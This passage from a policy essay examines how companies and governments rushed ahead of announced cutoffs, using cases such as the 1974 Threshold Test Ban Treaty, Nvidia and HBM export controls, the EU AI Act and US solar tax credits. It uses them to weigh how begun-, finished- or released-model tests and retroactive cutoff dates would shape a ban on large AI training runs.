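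The rush might have been bigger if the two militaries had still wanted larger warheads. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, notes that missiles carrying several warheads had greatly reduced the need for very powerful tests. The two largest Soviet underground tests, of about 4.2 and 3.5 megatons, took place in the autumn of 1973, well before the treaty was signed. AI developers have not lost interest in larger models in the same way, so a similar delay before a ban took effect would probably give them a stronger reason to hurry than the militaries had.

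Soviet tests became much smaller after the deadline. The 20 underground tests at Novaya Zemlya before 31 March 1976 averaged about 1.19 megatons, and the 19 afterwards averaged about 100 kilotons. Weapons laboratories wanted to test as close to the limit as they could, and since yields are hard to predict, the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. AI developers would also train models close to a FLOP limit, but they would need less tolerance because they can calculate the size of a run in advance.

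### The battleship *Mutsu*

In the summer of 1921, the United States invited the other main naval powers to a conference in Washington on limiting their fleets. On the opening day, 12 November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building battleships and scrap nearly all those under construction. He named the ships to be scrapped, including Japan's *Mutsu*, which had officially entered service 19 days earlier, on 24 October.

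The American plan treated *Mutsu* as unfinished. Japan's delegates replied that the ship was complete and in commission, and they had strong political reasons to keep it, since Japanese schoolchildren had donated towards its cost. Some later accounts say that the navy hurried the ship into service before it was finished. This is plausible, because Japan had known about the conference for months. However, the official completion date doesn't show whether the navy rushed to meet it.

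Japan kept *Mutsu* and agreed to scrap an older battleship, *Settsu*, instead. The United States and Britain then wanted something in return. The treaty of February 1922 let the United States finish two battleships, *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, and scrap two older ones. The United States still had to give up a sister ship, *Washington*, which was about three-quarters built. Britain could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each, which became *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and would scrap four old ships once the new ones were ready.

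The exception preserved the ratio between the fleets but raised the limits for all three. Hughes had proposed long-term ceilings of 500,000 tons of battleships each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. The final figures were 525,000 and 315,000, an increase of 5%. The number of battleships with 16-inch guns, the most powerful ships in the three navies, rose much more, from two under the original plan to seven under the treaty.

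A dispute over a nearly finished AI model could follow the same course. If one government insisted that its model was complete, and its rivals accepted this only in exchange for finishing models of their own, negotiators could end up sparing several models instead of one. Completion would also be harder to judge than it was for a ship. Developers save a model's parameters at many points during training, and they can often use one of these saved versions. A government could therefore declare a model finished at almost any time, then argue that further training was only maintenance. Negotiators could avoid some of this by agreeing on a test of completion before anyone named particular models.

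### Between signature and entry into force

Signing a treaty usually doesn't make it binding. Each state has to ratify it, which in the United States normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the treaty enters into force only when enough states have done so. The Washington naval treaty entered into force 18 months after it was signed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed and more than 14 after its limit was meant to start.

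In 1976 each government separately announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit until the treaty was ratified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of apparently exceeding the limit, but the fall in yields at Novaya Zemlya shows that the pledge affected Soviet testing.

Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties limits what states may do before a treaty takes effect. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

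Article 18 would do little to prevent most rushes to train AI models. It applies only from signature, so it doesn't cover the negotiations, when governments already know roughly what is coming. The lawyers who drafted the convention for the United Nations wanted to cover that period, but the states that adopted it removed the provision. The duty also binds only states, not companies, and carries no automatic penalty. China is a party to the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though American officials regard many of its rules as binding custom.

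*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. If such a treaty's limits took effect a year after signature, a government could argue that larger runs were allowed until then, just as the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed large nuclear tests until March 1976. This argument is strong for an ordinary frontier model but fails for a run that might produce superintelligence, because nothing would be left for the treaty to prevent. Most runs in a rush would fall between those cases. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars signatories from defeating a treaty's purpose before it enters into force, does not clearly allow or forbid them, so a treaty meant to stop them would have to prohibit them explicitly.

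### What a sprint would do to a pause

States that sign a pause also care about who is ahead when it begins. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader's work. If the leader stops alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because there is less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed:

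catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, δ is about 13%, and diffusion initially provides about 80% of the follower's progress.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a follower that secretly resumes training catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's fuller model, where compute doubles every six months, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The leader has only this long to discover the breach and respond. As the time shrinks, each country has to pay for more monitoring to deter the other, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main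 example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan chose the costs and the national payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

Gan does not model a sprint before the pause, but the formula gives a rough idea of its effect. Suppose a country can gain two months of progress during the window, about what a developer would gain from moving nearly all its compute into research for six months. Leaving aside any extra diffusion during the sprint, the results are:

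| Who sprints | Lead when the pause begins | Follower's catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 months | 12 months |
| Leader only | 8 months | 13.8 months |
| Follower only | 4 months | 9.7 months |
| Both | 6 months | 12 months |

Each government would have a reason to rush before the pause, whatever it expected the other to do. If both rushed, neither would gain an advantage over the other, and both would be running more capable, and so more dangerous, models when the pause began.

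Buying chips early could do more damage to the agreement than training early. If the follower doubled its compute just before the pause, it would start with the stock it would otherwise have had six months later. If its compute then kept growing at the same rate, its initial catch-up time would be about 10.3 months instead of 12. The agreement in the main example would then become unworkable after about 13 months instead of 19. An inspector would see the same capability in both cases. Negotiators who wanted the pause to last would therefore need to count chips as well as models, starting before the signing.

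A successful sprint by the leader could also backfire. The longer lead would give it more time to respond to cheating, but might convince both sides that the leader would win if the race resumed. The follower would have less to gain from keeping the agreement. In Gan's main example, each country has half of the control over the outcome of a resumed race. If the leader's share is 55% and everything else stays the same, the agreement is workable for only 10.8 months, and at 60% for only 2.9 months. A leader with two extra months of progress could end up with a shorter pause, depending on how far the follower thought its chances had fallen.

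## Rushes the AI industry has already seen

AI companies have faced several rules they could anticipate. Chinese companies stockpiled chips ahead of American export controls, and data centre developers in Arizona hurried to apply for a tax break that the state was about to suspend. But AI developers don't seem to have hurried models onto the market before a cutoff date in the EU's AI Act, and there is no sign of a rush before New York's pause on permits. None of these rules banned training, so they are only indirect evidence of how AI developers would respond to a ban.

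### Nvidia's chips in 2023

Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made weaker versions for Chinese customers, and the US government later restricted those too. Chinese companies therefore had reason to expect any chip they could still buy might soon be restricted.

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. The orders were for $1 billion of chips that year, including about 100,000 of the weaker A800, and $4 billion in 2024. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* (2023) links the orders to fears of new restrictions. But ChatGPT had come out only nine months earlier and all four companies were building their own models, so they would have bought many of these chips anyway.

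The restrictions came on 17 October. In a filing that day, Nvidia (2023) told investors that they would take effect 30 days after publication, which meant mid-November. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2023), Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the deadline.

On 23 October the government then told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its most powerful data centre chips, including the A100, A800, H100 and H800, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports. This cut the window from a month to six days for the chips that mattered most to AI developers, and more than $5 billion of orders were at risk. The early start did not cover the RTX 4090, a gaming card on the original list.

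The government did not publicly explain the change, so it may or may not have been a response to the early deliveries. The government had used the same method in 2022, when it sent letters to Nvidia and other companies before publishing its first chip rule. Such letters can work quickly because so few companies make the restricted chips. There are also few frontier developers, and in June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's models by emergency order.

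### Memory chips in 2024

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. China's Huawei, which designs the Ascend series of AI chips, relied mainly on Samsung.

Chinese companies began stockpiling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) months before the United States restricted it. Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been buying more from Samsung since early 2024 because they expected controls, according to an August 2024 Reuters report cited in Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024). The United States announced the controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December.

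The chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in those last four weeks, more than half of the 13 million stacks they estimate for China's total foreign supply. Grunewald and Akula (2026) value the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion in *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight memory stacks, so 7 million would be enough for about 875,000 chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. At that rate, China would need three and a half years to produce as many stacks as it imported in one month. Grunewald and Akula forecast that China would produce about 7 million in 2026, enough to match that month's imports in one year.

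Sources agree that there was a rush but disagree on how much of it happened in the final month, so the timing is less certain than these figures suggest. Patel and colleagues attribute the 7 million stacks to the month between announcement and enforcement, but also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", so some may have shipped in October or November. They imply that Samsung had shipped 4.4 million stacks at other times, whereas Grunewald and Akula put its shipments before the announcement at 6 million. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* describes a report that Huawei made most of its purchases between August 2024, when it learned of the plan, and December.

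A shorter formal window would therefore have prevented only part of the stockpiling. Grunewald and Akula note that the government had been signalling the controls for nine months. They want future controls to come with as little notice as possible, even if that leaves less time to persuade allies. Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls on chipmaking equipment about six months later, or not at all, and Patel and colleagues report that Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of machines. If countries banned training on different dates, developers could similarly move their last runs to wherever training was still legal.

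In 2024, CXMT bought years' worth of equipment because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, a blacklist that makes it very hard for American companies to sell to a foreign one. The government left CXMT off the list. This is good evidence that a company will spend heavily when a ban is only a prospect, although the equipment was useful to CXMT either way.

### The H20 in 2025

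Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rule. It has about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training but is better suited to inference. In 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in case Washington restricted it too. In early 2025 they asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The orders were worth more than $12 billion, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA.

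The companies received only part of their order. On 9 April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reports that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s since late January and could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter. The rush orders imply a price of about $12,000 a chip, so $4.6 billion would buy around 380,000 chips. Even if all of them went to the three companies, they would have received less than 40% of their order in that period.

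Judging by Nvidia's accounts, these sales were unusually large. Without the licence rule, Nvidia would have sold $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter. In the previous financial year, China provided 13.1% of its $130.5 billion revenue, or about $4.3 billion a quarter from all products. H20 sales alone would have been about two-thirds above that average, while Nvidia's total revenue was about 35% above its quarterly average for the previous year. The comparison is imprecise because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where it sends the bill, which isn't always where the chips go.

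Part of the increase came from ordinary demand, because companies needed more chips to run a popular model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released in January 2025. But a Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that every major company in the industry had been stockpiling H20s because they expected the restriction. The deadline probably affected the timing of the purchases more than whether companies made them.

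The shortage they feared did not last. By September 2025 the government had indicated it would license the H20 after all, and by early 2026 it had decided to let China buy the more powerful H200. Companies that had stockpiled H20s were left with older chips just as better ones became available. But they had been able to use the chips in the meantime, so they lost less from the reversal than a speculator would have.

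### Model releases around the EU's cutoff date

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 111*, general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 get two extra years to comply. Lawyers at Simmons & Simmons pointed out this advantage beforehand in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*. The EU published the cutoff more than a year in advance, so a developer that wanted the extra time could have planned for it.

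If developers had rushed, their releases would have clustered just before 2 August and thinned out afterwards. The table lists the major language models released closest to that date by five American developers and the French developer Mistral.

| Developer | Last release before the cutoff | First releases after it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3-pro, 10 June | gpt-oss, 5 August; GPT-5, 7 August |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 22 May | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August |
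| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November |
| xAI | Grok 4, 9 July | Grok 4 Fast, 19 September |
| Meta | Llama 4, 5 April | None in 2025 |
| Mistral | Magistral, 10 June | Mistral Medium 3.1, 12 August |

The releases don't cluster before the cutoff. Only Grok 4 and Deep Think came out in the six weeks before it, and four of the models in the table came out in the two weeks after. The numbers are small and depend on which models count as major, but GPT-5 alone is strong evidence against a rush, because it was OpenAI's most important release of the year and came out less than a week after the cutoff. OpenAI also postponed gpt-oss in July to run more safety tests, which pushed its release past the cutoff.

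The AI Act probably did not prompt either of the two sets of releases that could look like a rush. Google released Deep Think on the last day that qualified, but it was a slower, more thorough mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on the market. Three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, released strong models in July, but they were competing to lead in downloadable models, and a large AI conference took place in Shanghai at the end of the month. The Act also exempts many open models from some of its duties.

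Developers had little to gain from meeting the cutoff. The law didn't stop them from releasing models afterwards, and most of the new duties concerned documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, managing risks. Penalties did not begin until 2 August 2026, so a developer that met the cutoff avoided at most one year of possible fines. datenschutz notizen's *EU AI Act obligations for general-purpose AI models take effect* notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had also signed a voluntary code that helps companies comply. Meta had refused to sign, which might have given it more reason to hurry, but it released no major language model between April and August.

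Some developers may not have needed to hurry. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count later versions built from the same large training run as the same model. If Anthropic built Claude Opus 4.1 on the same run as Opus 4, it could release the new version in August and keep the extra time it had gained in May.

Amendments to the Act in 2026 added another cutoff. Companies must mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, but those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start. EU negotiators agreed on the amendments on 7 May, and Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) says they took effect on 27 July. Companies therefore had about twelve weeks from the agreement to release a system and qualify for the four-month delay. Nobody appears to have measured whether any did, and a rush for so small a benefit would be surprising.

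The amendments also postponed a cutoff that offers a much longer exemption. High-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, can avoid the Act's requirements indefinitely if they are on the market before those requirements apply and their designs don't change significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) The cutoff moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices. Companies could gain more by releasing a system before this cutoff, so late 2027 is a better test of whether grandfathering causes a rush than August 2025 was.

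### Data centre sites in 2026

The clearest rush involving data centres was to get a tax break in Arizona. Since 2013 the state has exempted data centres from sales tax on their equipment if they invest a minimum amount within five years ($50 million in larger counties). On 9 June 2026 Republican legislators announced a budget deal that included a three-year pause on new exemptions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Arizona Weighs Data Center Tax Break Pause* (2026). Governor Katie Hobbs signed it on 13 June, and the pause began on 1 July.

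Axios' *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total* (2026) reports that developers submitted 113 applications for data center tax breaks between 15 and 30 June, compared with 123 in the previous 13 years. The June rate was about 270 times the daily average since 2013. The usual rate had probably risen during the AI boom, but no plausible increase could explain a jump that large.

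The rush produced far more applications than construction. A lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, guessed that close to half the applications were for expansions or new buildings at existing sites, and that most of the rest came from landowners with no tenants or firm plans. He doubted that most of them would lead to projects. Applying by 30 June kept the option of an exemption open at little cost, but the state had approved only 83 of the earlier 123 applications, and an approved applicant gets the exemption only if it then spends the money.

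New York gave developers less opportunity to do this. On 4 June 2026 its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. Instead, on 14 July she ordered an immediate pause of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centres of at least 50 megawatts. The order exempted applications that the state's environmental agency had already deemed complete and projects that needed only local permits (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

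Hochul also exempted data centres that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The exemption covered Empire AI, a research consortium, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Other projects were too small to be covered. The company DataBank was planning a 15-megawatt expansion in Orangetown, and its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal (2026) that the whole site would stay below 50 megawatts.

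There is no good evidence that developers filed early in New York. By May 2026, data centres had asked for nearly 12 gigawatts of connections to the state's grid, but more than 8 of those gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Most of the growth therefore came before the legislature passed its bill, and the AI boom explains it better than a rush to file does. Applications for 39 very large data centres were pending when the pause began, but that number doesn't show when developers filed them.

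Even a developer that saw New York's pause coming would have struggled to beat it. Arizona only required developers to submit a form, but in New York the agency had to accept the application as complete. For a large project, that usually requires a substantial environmental review first, and the six weeks between the legislature's vote and the order were probably too short to finish one.

Local governments have differed on whether to exempt pending projects from their moratoriums. Charlotte, North Carolina, exempted projects with valid building permits and complete applications from its 150-day pause. Oldham County, Kentucky, drafted a similar exemption for applications that developers had already filed but removed it from the final version, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), so filing early there would not have helped developers.

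Most local moratoria have given developers little reason to hurry. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that chip analysts at SemiAnalysis found only about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts of data centres planned in areas with moratoria were likely to be delayed. The count excludes a separate pause in Texas. The moratoria usually didn't cover the site, applied to permits the project didn't need, or ended before they could affect the schedule.

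### How close these cases come to a training ban

The chip controls are the closest precedent for a training ban, because they stopped new purchases but let companies keep using the chips they had. The response to them also suggests that developers might act before a ban became law. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which all train their own models, placed billions of dollars of orders before the US government had announced any restriction on the H20.

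But buying chips is easier than training a model. Chips work equally well whether they arrive a month or a year before the deadline, and the buyer can decide later how to use them. Nvidia and Samsung wanted to sell as many as possible before the deadline, so the limit was how much they could produce and ship. A developer rushing to train a model would have to prepare and finish the run on its own, and time it to end close to the cutoff.

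Developers could stockpile chips before a training ban too. If the ban were temporary, they could store chips until training resumed, as Chinese companies stored memory for processors that Huawei had yet to build. A permanent ban would give them little reason to buy training chips that they couldn't use by the deadline, except to run existing models.

Arizona's rush of applications is comparable to a rush to train only if a ban exempts runs that developers have registered or started. Developers could then register dozens of runs they might never finish, much as landowners applied for tax breaks on data centres they might never build. If the ban exempted only finished models, developers would have to pay for the training first. Another advantage of New York's test is that an official, rather than the developer, decided whether an application was complete.

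The EU's cutoff was the easiest of these deadlines to meet, because a company with a finished model can often release it a week earlier. Developers still released major models after the cutoff, so grandfathering alone is not enough to cause a rush. Under a training ban, however, a developer that missed the cutoff by six days could lose the right to use its best model, and OpenAI would have had a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to release GPT-5 on 1 August.

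## Cutoff dates set in the past

Developers knew the EU's August 2025 cutoff long before it arrived. A legislature can instead set a cutoff that has already passed when developers first hear of it. If a ban exempts only models that existed on 1 March, a developer that learns of the ban on 2 March can't qualify by training faster.

A cutoff date set in the past removes the reward for rushing, because developers have to stop using the new model once the ban takes effect. They can still train for benefits that outlast the model, such as experimental results, and they may bet that the date won't be upheld.

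### How firmly developers must believe in the date

Suppose a developer could bring forward a training run that costs c. If the ban never passes, it would have trained the model anyway, so hurrying makes little difference. If the ban passes and the cutoff holds, it loses c. If the ban passes but a court or the legislature has moved the cutoff to a later date, the model earns v dollars a month for the T months of the ban. With r as the probability that the cutoff holds, hurrying pays if:

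(1 − r) × vT > c

The probability that the ban passes does not affect whether hurrying pays, because the gain and the loss both arise only if it passes. Using the earlier figures of $1 billion a month for 36 months, and a run that costs $3 billion, hurrying pays unless the developer is at least 92% sure that the cutoff will hold. If three developers expect to split the protected income, the threshold falls to 75%. Any income during the window would raise both thresholds.

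A retroactive cutoff can fail even when most people expect it to survive. Drafters need a date that courts will accept and that legislators will still defend after companies have spent billions of dollars on training it would prohibit.

### Choosing the date

The obvious cutoff is the announcement date, which governments often use for tax changes. On 30 October 2024 the British government announced that the stamp duty surcharge on second homes would rise from 3% to 5% the next day. Buyers who had already exchanged contracts kept the old rate. When an earlier government introduced the surcharge, it gave four months' notice, from November 2015 to April 2016. Home sales jumped in March and fell sharply in April.

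Even a few days' notice can give companies time to beat a cutoff. German shipowners could once write off up to 40% of a new merchant ship's cost within five years, and promoters used this tax break to attract investors. On 25 April 1996 the government announced that it would end the break for ships ordered after 30 April. According to *Rückwirkende Abschaffung steuerlicher Begünstigung von Schiffbauverträgen*, a 1997 ruling by Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, companies signed more contracts after the announcement, including one on 30 April for a $32 million container ship from a Taiwanese yard. Parliament responded by moving the cutoff back to 25 April, after its finance committee had considered 1 January.

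A drafter could instead use the day a bill is introduced, which is easy to prove. But any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, and members introduce well over 10,000 in each two-year term, most of which never become law. If every bill on AI carried its own cutoff, developers would stop paying attention to the cutoffs. A cutoff would be more believable if it were the date on which a government or a committee majority committed itself to the ban.

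Sponsors should publish the cutoff date with the first version of their proposal, whichever date they choose. Sanders and Casar did not do this in September 2026. If they reintroduce their bill in 2027, they could still set the cutoff at the day of their original announcement. But a developer that had finished a model in the meantime could fairly object that it had no warning, and that objection would help it lobby for a later date.

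The third option is a date before anyone had proposed the law. The EU's deforestation regulation bars the sale of products such as beef, soya, cocoa and coffee from land deforested after 31 December 2020, according to the European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation*. The European Commission proposed the regulation in November 2021, and it entered into force in June 2023. The preamble states that an early cutoff removes any incentive to speed up clearing before the law begins, and that this particular date matches existing international commitments and limits disruption to supply chains.

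Parliament wanted the cutoff a year earlier than the Commission proposed, and the member states wanted it a year later. Even the latest of the three dates, 31 December 2021, had passed by the time Parliament and the member states negotiated in 2022, so the dispute could benefit only landowners who had already cleared their land.

The EU has since postponed the regulation's start without moving the cutoff. The European Parliament records that companies first had until 30 December 2024 to comply, then until 30 December 2025. Larger companies later received another year. Baker McKenzie (2025) still gave the cutoff as 31 December 2020 after the second delay. Keeping the two dates separate let the EU give companies more time to prepare without rewarding recent deforestation. A legislature could likewise delay the start of an AI ban without moving its cutoff.

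The EU's early cutoff date may not have prevented any clearing, because farmers can sell to countries without such a rule, and some may have doubted the EU would ever enforce it. Enforcing the cutoff also depends on satellite images that show when a forest disappeared, but no comparable public record shows when a developer trained a model.

An earlier date would catch more developers who acted in good faith. If a legislature set the cutoff a year before the announcement, it would ban models that companies had trained, released and sold when nobody expected a ban. The earlier cutoff would prevent more of the rushing prompted by rumours of a ban, but it would also provoke more opposition and be harder to defend in court.

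### Begun, finished or released

The law also has to state what must have happened by the cutoff. Each possible requirement encourages a different kind of rush if the cutoff is in the future and creates a different problem if it is in the past.

| By the cutoff, the developer must have | Rush if the date is ahead | Problem if the date has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Begun the run | Token starts | Runs already under way can keep growing |
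| Finished the run | Short runs and early stopping | Disputes over which saved version was final |
| Released the model | Launches with less testing | Models still in testing lose the exemption |

A test based on whether training has started is the easiest to exploit, because a developer with its code and data ready can launch a run in minutes. Suppose a developer spends $30 million, 1% of the cost of a $3 billion run, on a start that it may never continue. If the exemption would let it complete a model worth $36 billion, the net gain would be $33 billion. The start is worth making if the chance that the developer will need the exemption and use it is at least 1 in 1,100.

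A training run could also have no natural end. A developer could add chips and new data for years, and even enlarge the network, while claiming it was still the same run. A law that exempts runs based on when they started would need to cap their total computation and set a completion date.

If a ban exempts only models that finish training before the cutoff, developers gain nothing by starting token runs, but those with runs under way have a reason to stop early. Developers usually shrink the parameter updates towards the end of a run, which noticeably improves the model. A developer facing a cutoff could do this ahead of schedule and have a usable model, though a weaker one than it had planned. Developers would not begin runs they could not finish in time, so the rush would favour smaller models.

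A release test, which the EU's AI Act uses, is the simplest to check because customers notice when a model comes out. But the test penalises developers that spend longer testing their models before release. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, after months of testing and refinement. If a ban in early 2023 had exempted only released models, OpenAI would have been barred from releasing GPT-4 because it had waited. If the cutoff date were still in the future, a developer short of time could publish its model's parameters for anyone to download, which would prove the release but could not be undone.

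### The solar industry's rush to begin

American wind and solar developers recently faced a test based on when a project starts. On 4 July 2025 Congress cut short their federal tax credits, which are worth at least 30% of a project's cost. Projects have to be operating by the end of 2027 to qualify, unless construction began by 4 July 2026. Developers therefore had a year to begin as many projects as they could.

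For years, a developer could spend 5% of a project's cost to establish that construction had begun, even if it only bought equipment and put it in a warehouse. This was a cheap way to keep a tax credit available. If the developer would lose the whole 5% by dropping the project, spending it to keep a 30% credit still makes sense when the project has more than a one in seven chance of going ahead.

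President Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent developers from artificially speeding up their eligibility. In August 2025, the IRS's *Beginning of Construction Requirements* (2025) ended the 5% option for wind farms and all but the smallest solar projects. Developers now had to begin "physical work of a significant nature". Digging a foundation counted, but getting permits, arranging finance and clearing the site did not. Factory work could also count if the developer had signed a binding contract before the work began and the manufacturer didn't normally stock the part.

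The change created a small window of its own. A&O Shearman's *Highlights of the new sections 45Y and 48E wind and solar* notes that the change was not retroactive and that developers could still use the 5% option if they acted before 2 September. The new test set no minimum amount or cost of work, so a developer could qualify a large project with a modest start.

In June 2026, less than a month before the safe harbour deadline, the lawyer Anne Loomis said the focus was on "trying to grandfather as many projects as possible" (Norman, 2026, *US solar developers are getting creative—and risky—ahead of the safe harbour deadline*). By then developers had effectively secured tax credits for more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity, nearly enough to double the country's total. *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* (Groom, 2026) reports that many of these projects were still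 looking for buyers for their power. Wind turbine orders from April to June were the highest in three years, according to Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026).

Data centres were also increasing demand for electricity, so developers would have built some of these projects without a deadline. But the number of projects without buyers suggests that many developers began early mainly to keep the credit. *Renewables boom faces a Trump-era cliff* (Harder, 2026) reports that the industry's largest trade group expects growth to fall off a "cliff" as soon as 2028. The research group Energy Innovation expects the backlog to sustain construction until the end of the decade and new large projects to decline in the early 2030s.

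On 6 June 2026 a federal judge threw out the tighter definition, ruling that the IRS had not adequately considered how long the industry had relied on the 5% option, according to Holland & Knight's *Court Vacates IRS Notice 2025-42* (2026). One tax lawyer told Acharya (2026), in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*, that the ruling was unlikely to change behaviour with the deadline less than four weeks away. An AI agency that redefined "begun" after the law passed could face the same kind of lawsuit. A legislature can reduce that risk by putting the definition in the law itself.

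The IRS's continuous construction requirement for solar projects would backfire if drafters copied it for AI. The requirement is meant to stop developers from starting projects and abandoning them, and the IRS treats a project as meeting it if the project is operating by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year construction began. This makes sense for solar farms because the tax credit exists to get them built. Under a training ban, the same requirement would force developers to continue the runs that the government wanted to stop.

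### What courts allow

American courts have accepted retroactive dates meant to prevent a rush. The clearest case concerned pension plans that several employers shared. An employer that left such a plan owed money only if the plan collapsed within the next five years and a federal insurer chose to pay the benefits. Congress wanted departing employers to pay a fixed share of the plan's shortfall, but it worried that they would leave while it debated the bill. So the law, which President Carter signed on 26 September 1980, applied from 29 April.

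R.A. Gray & Co., a building firm in Oregon, left its plan on 1 June and received a bill for $201,359. It sued, and in *PBGC v. R.A. Gray* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it unanimously. The Court held that the Constitution required only a rational purpose for the earlier date, and that keeping employers from taking advantage of a slow legislative process was one. It doubted that employers were entitled to any warning, but they had received one anyway, because the bills Congress debated had all contained retroactive dates.

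Ten years later, in *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a tax change that applied further back in time. In October 1986 Congress had created an estate tax deduction for selling shares to a company's employee ownership plan. That December Jerry Carlton, who was managing an estate, bought shares in the telephone company MCI and sold them to its employee plan two days later, which saved the estate about $2.5 million in tax. Congress had not meant to reward such purchases, and in December 1987 it retroactively removed the deduction for them. In upholding the change, the justices again asked only whether the law pursued a legitimate purpose by rational means.

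They also noted that Congress had acted promptly and had made the law retroactive by only slightly more than a year. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the result, wrote that a period reaching back more than a year before the legislative session would raise serious constitutional questions. An AI ban that passed within a year of its announcement and used the announcement date as its cutoff would be well within the limits described in these cases. A cutoff several years earlier would be riskier. Both cases were about money, however, and a company forced to switch off its main product would probably look for other constitutional arguments.

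Drafters also have to state the date explicitly, because American courts presume that a law does not apply retroactively unless Congress has made its intention clear.

German courts start from a stricter rule, under which a law usually may not attach new consequences to a period that has already ended. Parliament has more freedom to change the future consequences of something people began earlier. In the shipping case, the Bundesverfassungsgericht left open which kind of change the cutoff made, because it found the cutoff lawful even under the stricter rule. The judges reasoned that parliament needs time to pass a law and that taxpayers may not use that time to defeat it. The government's promise to spare orders until 30 April didn't bind parliament. The company's case was also weaker because the investors who would finance the ship had not yet committed their money when parliament voted.

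One judge dissented, arguing that the government had in effect confirmed that the old rules would last until 30 April, so the company was entitled to rely on them. He pointed out that the government could have announced the end of the tax break without naming a later date. An AI ministry should likewise avoid mentioning a later date casually, since doing so could give developers a deadline to aim for and a legal argument for relying on the old rules until then.

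### Punishing use instead of training

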